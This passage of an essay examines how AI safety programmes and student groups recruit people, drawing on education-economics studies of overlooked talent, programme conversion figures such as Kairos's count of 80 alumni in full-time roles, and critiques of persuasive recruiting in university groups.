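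In spring 2025 SPAR described itself as a volunteer programme that typically took participants 5 to 20 hours a week, which comes to 70 to 280 hours over its 14 weeks. A capable student with an evening job may not have that time. MATS asks for 40 hours a week but now pays a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks and provides housing and food. When MATS surveyed its earlier alumni, 30% said they would have been willing to take part without a stipend. That suggests most would not have come unpaid, even knowing how useful the programme had been to them. Hobbhahn's account of his grant is also consistent with this.

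In the same MATS survey, 72% of alumni rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme. Many universities have nobody to provide it. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Remote mentoring is an obvious remedy, but SPAR, which offers it, now has about twelve applicants for every place. SPAR tells those it rejects that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and that the difference between success and failure can be small. A rejected student can still start a project if a professor at their university is willing to supervise it, but otherwise has to wait for the next round.

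Many of Bergal's testimonials describe personal invitations. Wu's friends pressed him to apply, someone in the Oxford group told Brewer about a fellowship, and Aric Floyd, who presents videos for 80,000 Hours, gives much of the credit to well-connected people who contacted him directly. Kairos says many field-building organizations have no good way to share leads about promising people, and calls this a major bottleneck. It is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, in which candidates can see and add to their own profiles or opt out. This could help someone in Turin whom no employer has met, but the database covers only people who have already joined a programme or applied for a job. A poor first impression might also follow a candidate from one programme to the next.

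A former employee of AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021, commented on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* that many respondents had asked for help that was already available, which suggests they didn't know about it. The commenter could remember the share only as somewhere between 20% and 70%, but even 20% is striking among people interested enough to fill in a survey about AI safety careers. The commenter estimated that about half of the respondents had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI risk. The share may have fallen since then, because the field now has many more programmes and much more publicity. However, the survey would not have included students who had never heard of AI safety.

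Rejection is probably also harder on outsiders. Kidd has pointed out that someone rejected by Harvard or Google can go to another good university or technology company, while AI safety, which he estimates has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, offers few alternatives. He suggests that many rejected applicants would do best to start a computer science PhD or take an ordinary technology job. An MIT student who follows this advice can still go to the club's dinners and hear about new openings, while someone in a city without a group has to stay interested alone.

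## Studies from other fields: does talent go unnoticed outside selective universities?

Some people have reached AI safety from Queensland or Wisconsin, but their careers don't show how many equally able people never entered the field. No controlled study in AI safety has examined this. Economists of education have better evidence on similar questions because they can start with records of students from before their careers began.

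A university can select able people, and it can also make them more successful than they would have been elsewhere. If Harvard mostly selects able people, its students are unusually promising when they arrive, and a recruiter has good reason to start there. If it mostly gives students contacts and a name that employers trust, many equally promising students are at other universities, and a funder might be able to give them some of the same advantages.

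### Waiting lists at the most selective American colleges

In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (2023), Chetty, Deming and Friedman tried to separate the two effects for the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges, which are the eight in the Ivy League plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Fewer than 0.5% of Americans attend one of these colleges, but a quarter of US senators graduated from one. The economists linked tax records and test scores to the admissions files of several of the twelve.

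They compared applicants admitted from a college's waiting list with applicants left on it. On average, the colleges put about 10% of applicants on the list and later admitted about 3% of those. The choice often depended on gaps in the incoming class, such as too few students from one region or a missing player in the orchestra.

Hidden ability could still have influenced which applicants a college admitted from its waiting list. If it had, other Ivy-Plus colleges should have admitted those applicants more often than the ones left on the list, but they admitted both groups at about the same rate. By comparison, applicants admitted in the ordinary way had a 50% chance at another Ivy-Plus college, and those rejected outright had less than 10%. The test would miss a quality that one college valued and the others ignored. Colleges also favoured rich applicants and the children of alumni when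 admitting from the waiting list, but leaving out those groups and athletes barely changed the results.

Chetty and colleagues then estimated how Ivy-Plus students would have done at a highly selective flagship, meaning a state's leading public university, such as Berkeley or Michigan.

| Outcome | Same students at a public flagship (estimate) | At an Ivy-Plus college |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a top 1% income at 33, predicted from employer or graduate school at 25 | 10.4% | 15.0% |
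| At an elite graduate school at 28 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| Working at a prestigious firm | 8.0% | 24.5% |

In the journal version, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) report that attending an Ivy-Plus college raises a student's chance of earning a top 1% income by 50% (60% in the 2023 paper), nearly doubles the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost triples the chance of getting a prestigious job.

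The 2023 paper attributes about 60% of the gap in elite graduate study between Ivy-Plus and flagship students to the colleges themselves, and the other 40% to selection. That split implies that about 2.5% of ordinary flagship students reached an elite graduate school. Ivy-Plus students were nearly five times as likely to reach one (11.7%), but at the same type of university they would have been about two and a half times as likely (6.2% against 2.5%). Judging students by results alone therefore exaggerates the difference in their promise. Open Philanthropy's survey has the same weakness, because it counted people after their universities had helped them.

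A ratio of two and a half is still a real difference in density, and it would probably be larger if the comparison were with universities less selective than Berkeley and Michigan. But these students were not hard to replace. For every person a college took from its waiting list, it turned away about 29 others who seem to have been just as promising on average. Many of them went to another elite college, but some did not.

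The study also gives recruiters reason to be cautious about relying on Harvard's admissions to select candidates. Among applicants with comparable test scores, those from the richest 1% of families were 58% more likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college than those from the middle class. Their advantage came from alumni parents, athletic recruitment and higher non-academic ratings, which did not predict better careers, whereas test scores and academic ratings did. *The Meritocratic Consensus and Stratification in Higher Education* (Bleemer and Rothstein, 2026) likewise describes American universities as highly stratified by both family background and earlier achievement. A programme that tested applicants itself could select on academic ability without these other preferences.

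The waiting-list results are the best available support for the claim that graduates of famous universities gain influence more easily. They are more relevant to AI policy than to technical research, where connections matter less. Even in policy, an advantage for one graduate may not benefit the field. If a Yale degree decides which of two equally able people gets a job at a think tank, the same amount of work gets done either way.

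Chetty and colleagues call a firm prestigious if it employs an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates for what it pays, so the tripling for prestigious firms partly means that these graduates go where others like them have gone. AI safety organizations that hire through friends could produce the same pattern. The study also concerns admission at about 18, whereas a student group meets people after a university has chosen them, so it does not measure the effect of joining a club at a university like Harvard.

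### Why average earnings barely change

Older research seems to contradict these findings. In *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, Dale and Krueger (2002) matched students who had applied to and got into similar colleges but attended different ones. Those who chose the more selective college earned about the same as the others.

The method compares students with the same set of offers because admissions officers see things that researchers can't, such as essays and references. Two students who impressed the same officers are probably more alike than two students with the same test scores. The comparison could still mislead if those who turned down the more selective college differed in some other way, such as by being more confident of succeeding anywhere.

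Dale and Krueger later repeated their analysis with official earnings records in *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*. When they controlled for the average test score of the colleges each student had applied to, the earnings gain from attending a more selective college was generally indistinguishable from zero. The gain remained large for Black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents had little education.

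Both sets of results can be right because they measure different parts of the income distribution. Suppose a famous college moves 5 graduates in every 100 from the 95th percentile of income to the 99.5th and does nothing for the other 95. The share in the top 1% rises by five percentage points, but the average rank rises by less than a quarter of a point. Chetty and colleagues found much the same pattern in their own data when they compared students with the same offers, as Dale and Krueger had done. Attending an Ivy-Plus college added about four percentage points to the chance of a top 1% income and very little to average earnings.

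The studies also measure colleges differently. Dale and Krueger ranked them by their students' average test scores, but those scores are a poor guide to how much more one highly selective college raises earnings than another. A study that uses this ranking could easily miss an effect specific to the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges.

Which result matters more for AI safety depends on how unequal people's contributions are. If a few people do most of the valuable work, effects at the top matter most and average earnings are a poor guide. If the field mainly needs many competent engineers and policy staff, Dale and Krueger's finding is more relevant, which suggests that ambitious students who went to a less selective college are a good group to recruit from. Neither study measured research quality, and a high income at 33 is a poor measure of it.

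Findings differ on who benefits most from attending a selective college. Dale and Krueger found the clearest gains among students from less advantaged families, while Chetty and colleagues found no significant difference by parental income. If Dale and Krueger are right, mentors and introductions may help a first-generation student at a public university more than a professor's child at Princeton.

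### Mathematicians with equal scores

To find out whether talent goes to waste, researchers need to measure ability before anyone succeeds. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six contestants, who attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. They traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians. Surveys of people already working in AI safety leave out those who never entered the field.

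The scores predicted later research. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a PhD in mathematics and about 4% more citations. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten department. That estimate is imprecise because only about nine contestants won a Fields Medal, but it suggests that a test at 17 can identify some exceptional people without reference to their university.

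Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score in the same year. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a PhD in mathematics than those from high-income ones, and only about half as likely to earn one at a top-ten department. They also published roughly 29% less and received roughly 43% fewer citations (converted from logarithmic regression coefficients of −0.34 and −0.56). Contestants from middle-income countries fell in between.

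If contestants from poorer countries had published at the same rate as those from rich countries, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers. Most of that gain would have come from middle-income countries, which sent far more contestants than low-income ones. A recruiter looking for overlooked mathematicians might therefore do better to start in Brazil or Turkey than in the poorest countries.

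Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why the gap exists. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder to get the same score, cared less about mathematics for its own sake, or needed a better-paid career. Worse universities at home are another likely cause. The researchers looked up medallists' jobs and found that medallists from poorer countries were no more likely to work in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs, so there is no sign that they had moved to other research.

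This body of work is the closest of the four to technical AI safety, which also draws on mathematical ability. But it compares countries rather than universities, and a student at Ohio State has far more opportunities than most contestants from a low-income country. The nearest American evidence that Agarwal and Gaule cite is a study in which children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. That study included children of every level of ability, so it can't show how much of the gap is wasted talent.

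The contestants had also already been noticed, since their countries had tested them and selected them to compete abroad, yet many still did no research. To help people like them, a programme would have to offer a mentor, money and somewhere to work, as well as telling them about the field. The study leaves out people who were never identified through a competition. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals, and ability is unlikely to be distributed so unevenly.

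### A personal offer to pupils in Michigan

*Closing the Gap* (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial of the University of Michigan's HAIL scholarship, which tested whether the university could reach able pupils who were not applying. Researchers used state records to identify 3,910 pupils across two school years who had strong grades and test scores and whose families were poor enough to qualify for subsidized school meals. They then randomly selected the schools whose pupils would receive the offer.

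Those pupils got a brightly coloured packet at home with a letter from the university's president. It praised their work, urged them to apply and promised four years of free tuition, worth $60,000, if they got in, with no financial aid forms to fill in. Their parents and head teachers also heard about the offer. Nearly all of them would have qualified for free tuition anyway, so the packet offered the pupils certainty but hardly any extra money. The other pupils received the university's usual brochures.

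| Result at the main campus | Usual brochures | Personal offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 26% | 68% |
| Gained admission | 15% | 32% |
| Enrolled | 12% | 27% |

The extra applicants were good. The offer raised applications by 42 percentage points and admissions by nearly 18, so the university accepted about 42% of the people whom the offer had persuaded to apply, compared with about 29% of all applicants. The staff who first scored the applications did not know who had received the offer.

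About half of the pupils had not been in the university's recruitment database. Those whom the offer persuaded to apply came more often from rural schools, far from the campus, with few similar classmates. Schools most often had only one eligible pupil, and a letter can reach pupils who are too spread out for a club.

*Degrees of Mobility*, published by Burland, Delaney and colleagues in July 2026, reported on the same pupils six years after they left school. The offer had raised the share with a degree from a highly selective college from 14% to 26%. It had no effect on the share who finished any degree, which was 63% in both groups, or on how many studied science and engineering or went to graduate school. In the results reported in 2021, the offer had seemed to bring in some pupils who would not otherwise have gone to college, but that effect disappeared when the records were updated.

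The researchers also learned that the admissions office promised some pupils in the offer group a transfer to the main campus after a year at a smaller one. These promises complicate the later results, but they can't explain the rise in applications, which came before them.

The new results strengthen the case that talent was going unnoticed. Of the pupils whose choice of college the offer changed, 77% would have finished a degree anyway, although the colleges they would have attended graduated only 52% of their low-income students. A recruiter looking at averages would not have expected to find such able students there. But sending them to a better-known university did not lead more of them to become scientists, so finding such students is only part of producing researchers.

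A later Michigan trial suggests that the kind of offer matters. The trial included 1,796 students, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Free Tuition Program Design on College Applications and Enrollment*. Inside Higher Ed reports that an unconditional promise of free tuition led more students to apply and enrol than a conditional offer or information about aid alone. A general advertisement for an AI safety course is closer to information about aid, while a personal invitation that includes the stipend and the exact steps for getting it would be closer to the promise.

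AI safety recruiters should still expect a much smaller effect. Pupils in Michigan already knew of the university and what a degree was for, while recruiters writing to students about AI safety would have to explain the subject and persuade them that it offers a career. The state also had test scores for every public school pupil, and no AI safety programme has a comparable list of undergraduates. The university's main campus had room for the extra students, about 150 a year. SPAR already turns most applicants away, so unless it also added mentors, more outreach would mostly change who gets in.

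A similar trial in AI safety would be feasible if it counted applications. Suppose 1% of strong computer science students at universities without an AI safety group would apply to a programme anyway, and a personal invitation raised this to 2%. A trial would need about 2,300 students in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned invitations by university rather than by student. Finding out whether any students became researchers because of the invitations would take several more years and a much larger sample.

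## Programme records: recruitment funnels and what their figures show

Nobody has run a trial of that kind in AI safety, but programmes do record how many people apply, finish and later get a job in the field. These records include many people who did not succeed in the field, whom the surveys and career histories mostly leave out. However, the organizers decide what to count, and they often publish the results while seeking members, staff or money.

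### The Stanford tree

Mukobi's 2022 plan for Stanford AI Alignment included a diagram of recruitment as a tree. Height represented time and commitment, and width represented the number of people.

The recruitment pool was every student the group could reach, including many who would never join an EA club. Organizers would write to mailing lists and ask professors for a few minutes at the start of a lecture. An hour-long session early in the term would offer free food and books, a talk on AI risk, a discussion and a short sign-up form for a reading group.

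The roots were the recruitment funnel. In the reading group, students would find out whether they understood the subject and wanted to work on it, and Mukobi expected a significant number to leave. To keep promising students from dropping out, organizers would send reminders, bring snacks and invite guests. They might also ask everyone who had done the reading to write a question in a shared spreadsheet, where the group could see who hadn't done it.

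Students who finished, were still interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become Core Members, the trunk of the tree. The group would then try to keep them through regular one-to-one talks and weekly work sessions where members shared their goals. Mukobi wrote that organizers would do everything they could to get each Core Member an impactful job. The branches were former members in such jobs, who would return as mentors and share job openings.

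Mukobi also estimated that one organizer working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight, hold five half-hour talks and run an event. Excluding the event, that is about 15 minutes of organizer time a week per reader and 30 minutes per Core Member. Four organizers could support 64 readers and 20 Core Members.

A student would experience the plan as a free meal, then an interesting reading group, then a friendly community, and finally the pleasant surprise of being told they were ready to apply for a job. Small steps help people who lack confidence, but they can also take someone a long way towards a new career without ever requiring them to decide on it.

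Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students the group steered into useful work who would not otherwise have done it. Mukobi thought maximizing this number alone was probably a bad strategy, and also wanted to consider how good those people turned out to be, the sense of community and the group's reputation on campus. In June 2023 Mukobi called the first year quite successful but said the group had diverged significantly from some of the plans. A Washington Post article reprinted that year in the Anchorage Daily News reported that 100 students had completed the group's discussions. Completions are much easier to count than changed careers, and the 100 may include students who had already decided to work on AI safety and students who never did.

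### What the groups count

Most programmes use some version of five measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Applications, or names on a form | Free food and events in the news also raise it |
| Completions | People still attending at the end, often as a share of those who started | It depends heavily on whom the group admits |
| Highly engaged members | People who pass the group's own test of commitment | Every group has a different test |
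| Career changes | People who take a job or training place, or who say they plan to | Some of them would have done so anyway |
| Cost per career change | Spending divided by career changes | Any error in the count of career changes carries over |

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative has published unusually detailed figures. In 2025-26 it received 359 applications for its introductory courses and accepted about 169 people. Technical groups ended at about 50% of their starting size and policy groups at 85%. If everyone accepted started, about 100 people finished. The group has 50 to 100 active members, and more than 15 went on to paid fellowships or full-time roles.

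Fifteen people are 4% of the applicants, 9% of those accepted and 15% of those who finished, so a group can report very different conversion rates from the same records. None of these rates is quite right, because some of the successes began before the course. Parv, now chief of staff at the evaluation group METR, was already helping to run the Georgia Tech group in 2024-25. The course also reached people beyond the campus group. Of the 169 accepted, 75 took it online, 27 were not students and only 70 were undergraduates.

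Yixiong and Parv described the previous year's course as having high recall and low precision, meaning that nearly all engaged members had taken it but most participants did not become engaged members. The group looks for new organizers among people who have finished the course, which makes the high recall less impressive. The low precision is not a failure if the other participants learned something and made up their own minds.

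Participants' plans are a poor substitute for data on what they later did. After Georgia Tech's first course, in 2022, about 15 of the 33 participants planned to work in AI safety. In spring 2025, eight people joined the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative's research-skills training, and Yixiong and Parv reported that most of them planned to become full-time AI safety researchers. A year later the group closed that programme because only 2 of about 40 participants still worked with it. Some of the others may be doing well elsewhere, but someone who had read only the earlier report would have expected a much better result.

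Policy courses seem to keep more of their participants than technical ones. This was the case at Georgia Tech. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that two policy courses at Harvard and MIT in 2022 kept 14 of 15 people, while fewer than half stayed in the large technical course. Technical courses may attract more people who are curious about AI in general. At the University of British Columbia, more than 150 people joined the group's online chat, about three times as many as took part in its programmes. Lucy and Josh easily beat their target of getting one to three students really excited, although their course hardly changed participants' career intentions.

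There are fewer figures for workshops. Kairos considers short residential workshops the best method it knows for moving people who have already heard of AI safety into full-time work, and planned six between June and November 2026, each for about 30 people. When it took over the Global Challenges Project, Kairos said the data it had seen suggested a strong track record. The enthusiasm that organizers reported after the two Harvard and MIT retreats in 2022 is hard to interpret, because "multiple participants" out of 85 attendees could mean three people or thirty.

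### Estimates by outsiders

Arb Research, a consultancy, assessed AI Safety Camp, a programme in which beginners do research in teams. Its best estimate was that 7.9% of participants became AI safety researchers because of the camp. People with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to answer a survey, so Arb also calculated the rate on the assumption that the camp had converted nobody who did not reply, which gave 4 people out of 249, or 1.6%. This lower figure is almost certainly too pessimistic, but it shows how much a conversion rate can depend on assumptions about people who did not reply.

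Arb expected 5-10% of participants to become new researchers if the camp continued unchanged, and the camp's organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year. If the camp had 100 participants a year, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000. At a rate of 1.6%, the upper figure would be nearly $190,000. All of these costs might be low compared with a researcher's salary, but the range is too wide to help a funder choose between two good programmes.

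A second approach is to estimate how much research a programme adds. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* models several programmes, including a student group at a top-tier university. It measures their benefit in "quality-adjusted research years", so one excellent researcher can count for more than several mediocre ones. The model puts the group's cost at $350,000 and its expected counterfactual benefit at 50 quality-adjusted research years, or $7,000 per quality-adjusted research year. It counts only technical research, which excludes policy work. Adjusting for quality is better than just counting people, but it still requires guessing how good a student's future research will be.

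### Eighty people in full-time jobs

The largest count for programmes linked to student groups comes from Kairos, which identified around 80 former participants in full-time roles at core AI safety organizations. An AI agent used all of Kairos's past participant data to search for people who now worked in the field, and Kairos checked each result by hand. It counted only organizations it considered committed to AI safety or policy, by what it calls a relatively high bar.

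Kairos calls 80 a conservative estimate, and the true count is probably higher, since an automated search will miss anyone with little public information about their job. But the number is a poor guide to a typical participant's chances. SPAR alone had 309 participants in its autumn 2025 round, so the 80 are at most about a quarter of everyone who has taken part in a Kairos programme, and other rounds and programmes must make the true share much smaller.

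Kairos believes a large fraction of the 80 are in the field because of its programmes, though this is harder to establish. Its programmes reach people early, many of the 80 had attended no other organization's programmes, and it surveys participants before and after. This is reasonable evidence that Kairos played a part. But someone who has attended only Kairos's programmes may also have read about AI risk for years or have friends in the field, and a survey at the end of a programme records what people intend to do rather than what they later do.

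The number of people Kairos added to the field is 80 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*), where *a* is the share of the 80 who would have entered anyway and *r* is the share of the rest who took posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled. If a third would have entered anyway, about 53 remain. If half of those 53 displaced equally good applicants, about 27 remain.

| Share who would have entered anyway | No posts would have gone to equally good applicants | A quarter would have | Half would have | Three-quarters would have |
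|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| One third | 53 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| Two thirds | 27 | 20 | 13 | 7 |

BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course gives some idea of how large *a* might be. Since applying, 105 of its alumni had moved into roughly full-time AI safety work. Only 20 of them had expressed no interest in such a career on their applications, and BlueDot thought most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 had already wanted to enter it. If the same share of Kairos's 80 people were additional, that would be about 15, before allowing for posts that others would have filled. This estimate is probably too low, because some people who already wanted the career might not have got into it without help. But Georgia Tech's organizers have also noticed that almost everyone in their group who got a competitive fellowship, or seems likely to stay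 in the field, had shown an interest early on.

Programmes also add to the field's work by helping people enter sooner. If the 27 people who would have entered anyway started six months earlier, the field gained about 13 years of work. The 53 others would supply 265 years if each worked for five years. Someone who expects the next two years to be decisive would count only 106 years from those 53, and so would give more weight to the 13 years gained from earlier entry.

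The value of *r* depends on the job and is highest where many good people compete for one post. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was no longer of researchers but of generalists, people who can manage projects and start organizations. A generalist among the 80 is therefore more likely than a researcher to be a real addition to the field, but Kairos has not broken down the 80 by type of work.

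Adding up different organizations' counts would make matters worse, because a Georgia Tech student who went through SPAR and then MATS could be counted as a success by all three. Surveys can avoid this by asking people to divide the credit. Bergal and Zabel reported in 2022 that respondents to Open Philanthropy's research gave EA groups 6-7% of the credit they assigned to EA and related sources, and that two-thirds to three-quarters of this went to student groups. Student groups therefore received only 4-5% of the total credit, though a group with a small share can still matter a great deal to a few people.

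Kairos could improve its estimate by having the same agent search for people whom SPAR narrowly rejected, which would give it the comparison group that other talent programmes lack. SPAR rejects thousands of people a round, so there should be plenty of close cases.

### Faster careers and more applications

Kairos estimates that its best participants, perhaps the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, now start making a difference in five to nine months instead of one to three years. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency.

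Some of the change may come from measuring too soon. Suppose 24 people enter the field after a workshop, one a month for two years, with an average wait of about a year. A check after 12 months would find only the first 12 people, whose average wait was about six months. Kairos was founded in mid-2024 and most of its participants joined later, so those who will take two or three years to enter the field cannot be counted yet. The estimate would also be too low if staff judged people promising partly because they moved quickly.

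A student with no research experience is unlikely to be useful within nine months. In a 2025 comment on Yixiong and Parv's review, a member of the University of Chicago's group guessed that such students still need three years or more to join an organization that does good research, and that a group can shorten this by about a year. This is compatible with Kairos's estimate, which covers a few of its strongest participants.

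According to Kairos, many more of SPAR's applications now seem to be of lower quality, and the number of good ones has grown more slowly than the total. If a fifth of the earlier round's 2,400 applications were strong and an eighth of the latest 6,000 are, strong applications rose by 56%, from 480 to 750, while total applications rose by 150%. With 500 places, SPAR would then have to reject 250 strong applicants.

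The rise in applications is also weak evidence that recruiters are improving. Many applicants told Kairos that recent events, such as the news about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, had prompted their interest. If more students find the subject without a club, *a* will rise, and more of a student group's value will come from what it teaches them.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Attendance is a fair sign of interest as long as nobody is trying to raise it. An organizer who needs higher attendance for a grant application can get it by offering better food, even if students are no more interested in AI safety.

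The same can happen further down the funnel. Suppose one group admits 100 students, of whom 50 finish and 10 later enter the field. Another admits only the 40 keenest, of whom 34 finish and 8 enter the field. The second group has better completion (85% against 50%) and conversion (20% against 10%) rates. But if all eight of its entrants were keen enough to have entered the field anyway, and the first group's ten included four who had never heard of AI safety before joining, the first group did more good.

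Organizers generally favour selectivity. In the poll reported in *AI Safety University Organizing*, they voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses, and all agreed that groups should be selective about membership and remove inactive members. This is sensible, since discussions go better when participants want to be there. But removing inactive members also raises the share of active members, even if nobody becomes more active.

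Career changes are a better target than attendance because they are closer to what funders want, but they are also riskier for students. An organizer whose funding depended on placements would have a reason to encourage an undecided student to apply now instead of finishing a degree, and to spend less time on counterarguments. Speed would be an even worse target, because the quickest way into the field may be to drop something else. The published records do not show that Kairos or any other funder pays groups by results in this way, but organizers can feel the same pressure if placements earn them praise.

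Mukobi's answer in 2022 was to combine the count with a judgement of quality. Bergal and Zabel, working for Open Philanthropy, similarly acknowledged that the results of group organizing are hard to measure, and relied largely on their view of the organizers. They worried especially that ambitious organizers who understood the ideas poorly could misrepresent them to more people. Such judgements are harder to game than a count, but they depend on the funder knowing the organizer well, which is easier at universities the funder's staff already visit.

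### What the counts leave out

A student put off at a first meeting usually leaves no record except an email address. Bergal and Zabel admitted they could be wrong about such students in either direction, since poor organizers might do little lasting harm or might have kept some of the most promising students away. To find out, a group would have to write to everyone who left and ask why, preferably through someone who did not run the course.

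People who enter the field and later leave can still be counted as successes in the totals. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a 2026 essay by a participant in Kairos's residency for generalists, describes a fellow resident who was about to make a major life change for the field, burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional path. The essay argues that if someone leaves within six months, or spends those months unhappy and badly managed, "the conversion statistic has hidden a lot". Counting people again after two and five years would be an easy remedy. Kairos's count of 80 does exclude anyone who had already left, because all 80 were in their jobs when Kairos searched for them.

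The figures also don't measure the quality of people's judgement. A student who thinks hard about the arguments and decides that another problem matters more has used the course well, but appears in the figures as a dropout, while one who accepts everything appears as a success. Mukobi did say it was fine for people to discover that the work was not for them. A group could test judgement fairly easily by asking participants, before and after the course, to give the best argument against its main claims. Better answers at the end would be a sign that the course had taught them something, whatever career they chose.

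A career count also assumes that each person's work makes AI safer. Mukobi considered a pessimistic case in which the group produced as many people who made AI more powerful as who made it safer. Mukobi thought the group would still be worthwhile, because far more people already worked on making AI powerful than on making it safer, and one more would change little.

A commenter on Kairos's announcement doubted this. The commenter argued that if AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine people who make their systems stronger, and can always find the nine because they pay high salaries, then the supply of safety researchers limits the companies' progress, and training more could speed it up. An organizer of another student group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome and also supports policy work. The commenter was not satisfied and wanted a robust programme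 to encourage people to leave jobs in which they were making things worse. Whether the 80 are a benefit depends partly on who is right, which a better count would not settle.

### Shared databases of candidates

Programmes also keep records so they can pass applicants on to recruiters. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026), an essay by the director of a field-building organization, describes the current process. A recruiter asks an organization such as BlueDot for its list of applicants who have agreed to share their details, searches the spreadsheet by hand and copies out suitable names. Those applicants then answer mostly the same questions on a new form. The essay's author had filled in more than ten applications.

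Kairos hopes to replace these lists with Talent Commons, which several American field-building organizations are trying out. Kairos wants it to become the usual place to look for candidates. It might later handle joint applications to several programmes and track what happens to people after each programme.

Kairos calls the database "consent-first" and gives candidates the right to see their whole profile and to opt out. These are substantial protections, given former organizers' complaints that groups kept notes on students without telling them. How well they work will depend on details missing from Kairos's announcement, such as when candidates are asked to agree and whether an organization that has already copied a profile must delete it. Consent would also mean less if every employer came to use the database, because few students would then refuse to join.

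80,000 Hours has advertised on Escape the City for someone to develop its own candidate database. The advertisement says a successful first year would include significantly more high-quality candidates whose details the organisation can share, and better rules on consent and acceptable use. Goodhart's law could apply here too, since the same person would be responsible for both growing the database and limiting what goes into it.

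If Talent Commons starts tracking results, members' right to delete their profiles will make its figures harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people join and 100 of them enter the field. If 200 of the others then delete their profiles after a bad experience, the success rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, although nobody's career has changed. Kairos could correct for this by keeping an anonymous count of deleted profiles.

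## Organizers' accounts: persuasion and conversion in student groups

The best evidence of how organizers talked to students who changed career comes from organizers and students who have written about their own groups, since counts of career changes don't show this. Much of the public argument goes back to two critiques, Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens* (2022) and Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). Both are about general EA groups, though Banerjee mainly objects that they turn newcomers into people who put AI safety first.

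### Hawking's case against persuasion

Hawking had known about EA for years before university but stayed away from the local group. Its invitation to book a walk with a committee member, who would explain EA and give career advice, reminded Hawking of a student religious society. (Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to feel a similar suspicion of AI safety.) A friend of Hawking's at another university took the introductory course. In the first session, the organizers asked for criticism and thanked the friend for it, but gave no satisfying answer. They then built on the disputed claims and never returned to the objection.

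Hawking found three practices especially troubling. Some organizers introduced EA by reading from a script. Some recorded their conversations with students in customer-management software without asking the students. Many saw their job as persuading people of certain conclusions, while Hawking thought they should explain the ideas and let students judge for themselves. One organizer admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

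A script can help a nervous new organizer avoid mistakes, and notes on a student can save them from answering the same question twice. Both are a problem mainly because the student doesn't know about them. Hawking's rule of thumb is to avoid anything that many people would find creepy if they found out, and an organizer could meet that standard by asking permission to take notes. Persuasion is harder to fix, because an organizer can be open about wanting to convince someone and still never mention the best objection.

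Hawking worried most about which students stay, and illustrated this with two invented students, Alice and Bob, at the first session of an introductory course. Alice has met communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and other people with a new view of what matters most. She expects their arguments to be hard to answer on the spot, so she suspends judgement. When she disputes some assumptions, the organizers thank her and carry on, and she is unimpressed. Bob arrived at university feeling aimless and would quite like someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him, and he wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong. He partly wants them to be right, because then he would have important work and a close group of friends.

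An organizer who wants more committed members will find Bob much more rewarding. Bob may soon run sessions himself, and he will tend to recruit in the way that worked on him. Hawking imagined an organizer who produces ten committed members a year, two of whom become organizers. People using that method would soon account for most of the movement's growth, even if other methods attracted better critics.

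How much the effect compounds depends on details such as who stays and who becomes an organizer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each year's newcomers are like Alice and half are like Bob. A group run by Alices keeps half of each type, while a group run by Bobs keeps 20% of the Alices and 60% of the Bobs. Groups with mixed leadership fall in between. Suppose also that a Bob who stays is twice as likely as an Alice who stays to become an organizer the next year.

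| Year | Alices among organizers | Alices among those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 24% | 32% |
| 3 | 19% | 31% |
| 4 | 18% | 30% |

Most of the decline comes early. The shares then settle because every autumn brings a new class that is half Alices, so Hawking's argument doesn't imply that sceptics disappear altogether. But if the group's reputation kept half of the Alices away from the first meeting, the shares would settle at about 9% and 16%. Organizers would find this very hard to notice, since they never meet the students who stay away.

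Hawking thought the loss mattered because EA was short of the people it was putting off. A survey of EA leaders had ranked expertise in AI sixth among EA's shortages, behind policy expertise, management, good judgement about priorities, entrepreneurship and social skills. Someone with excellent judgement about priorities is likely to dispute claims made in an introductory talk.

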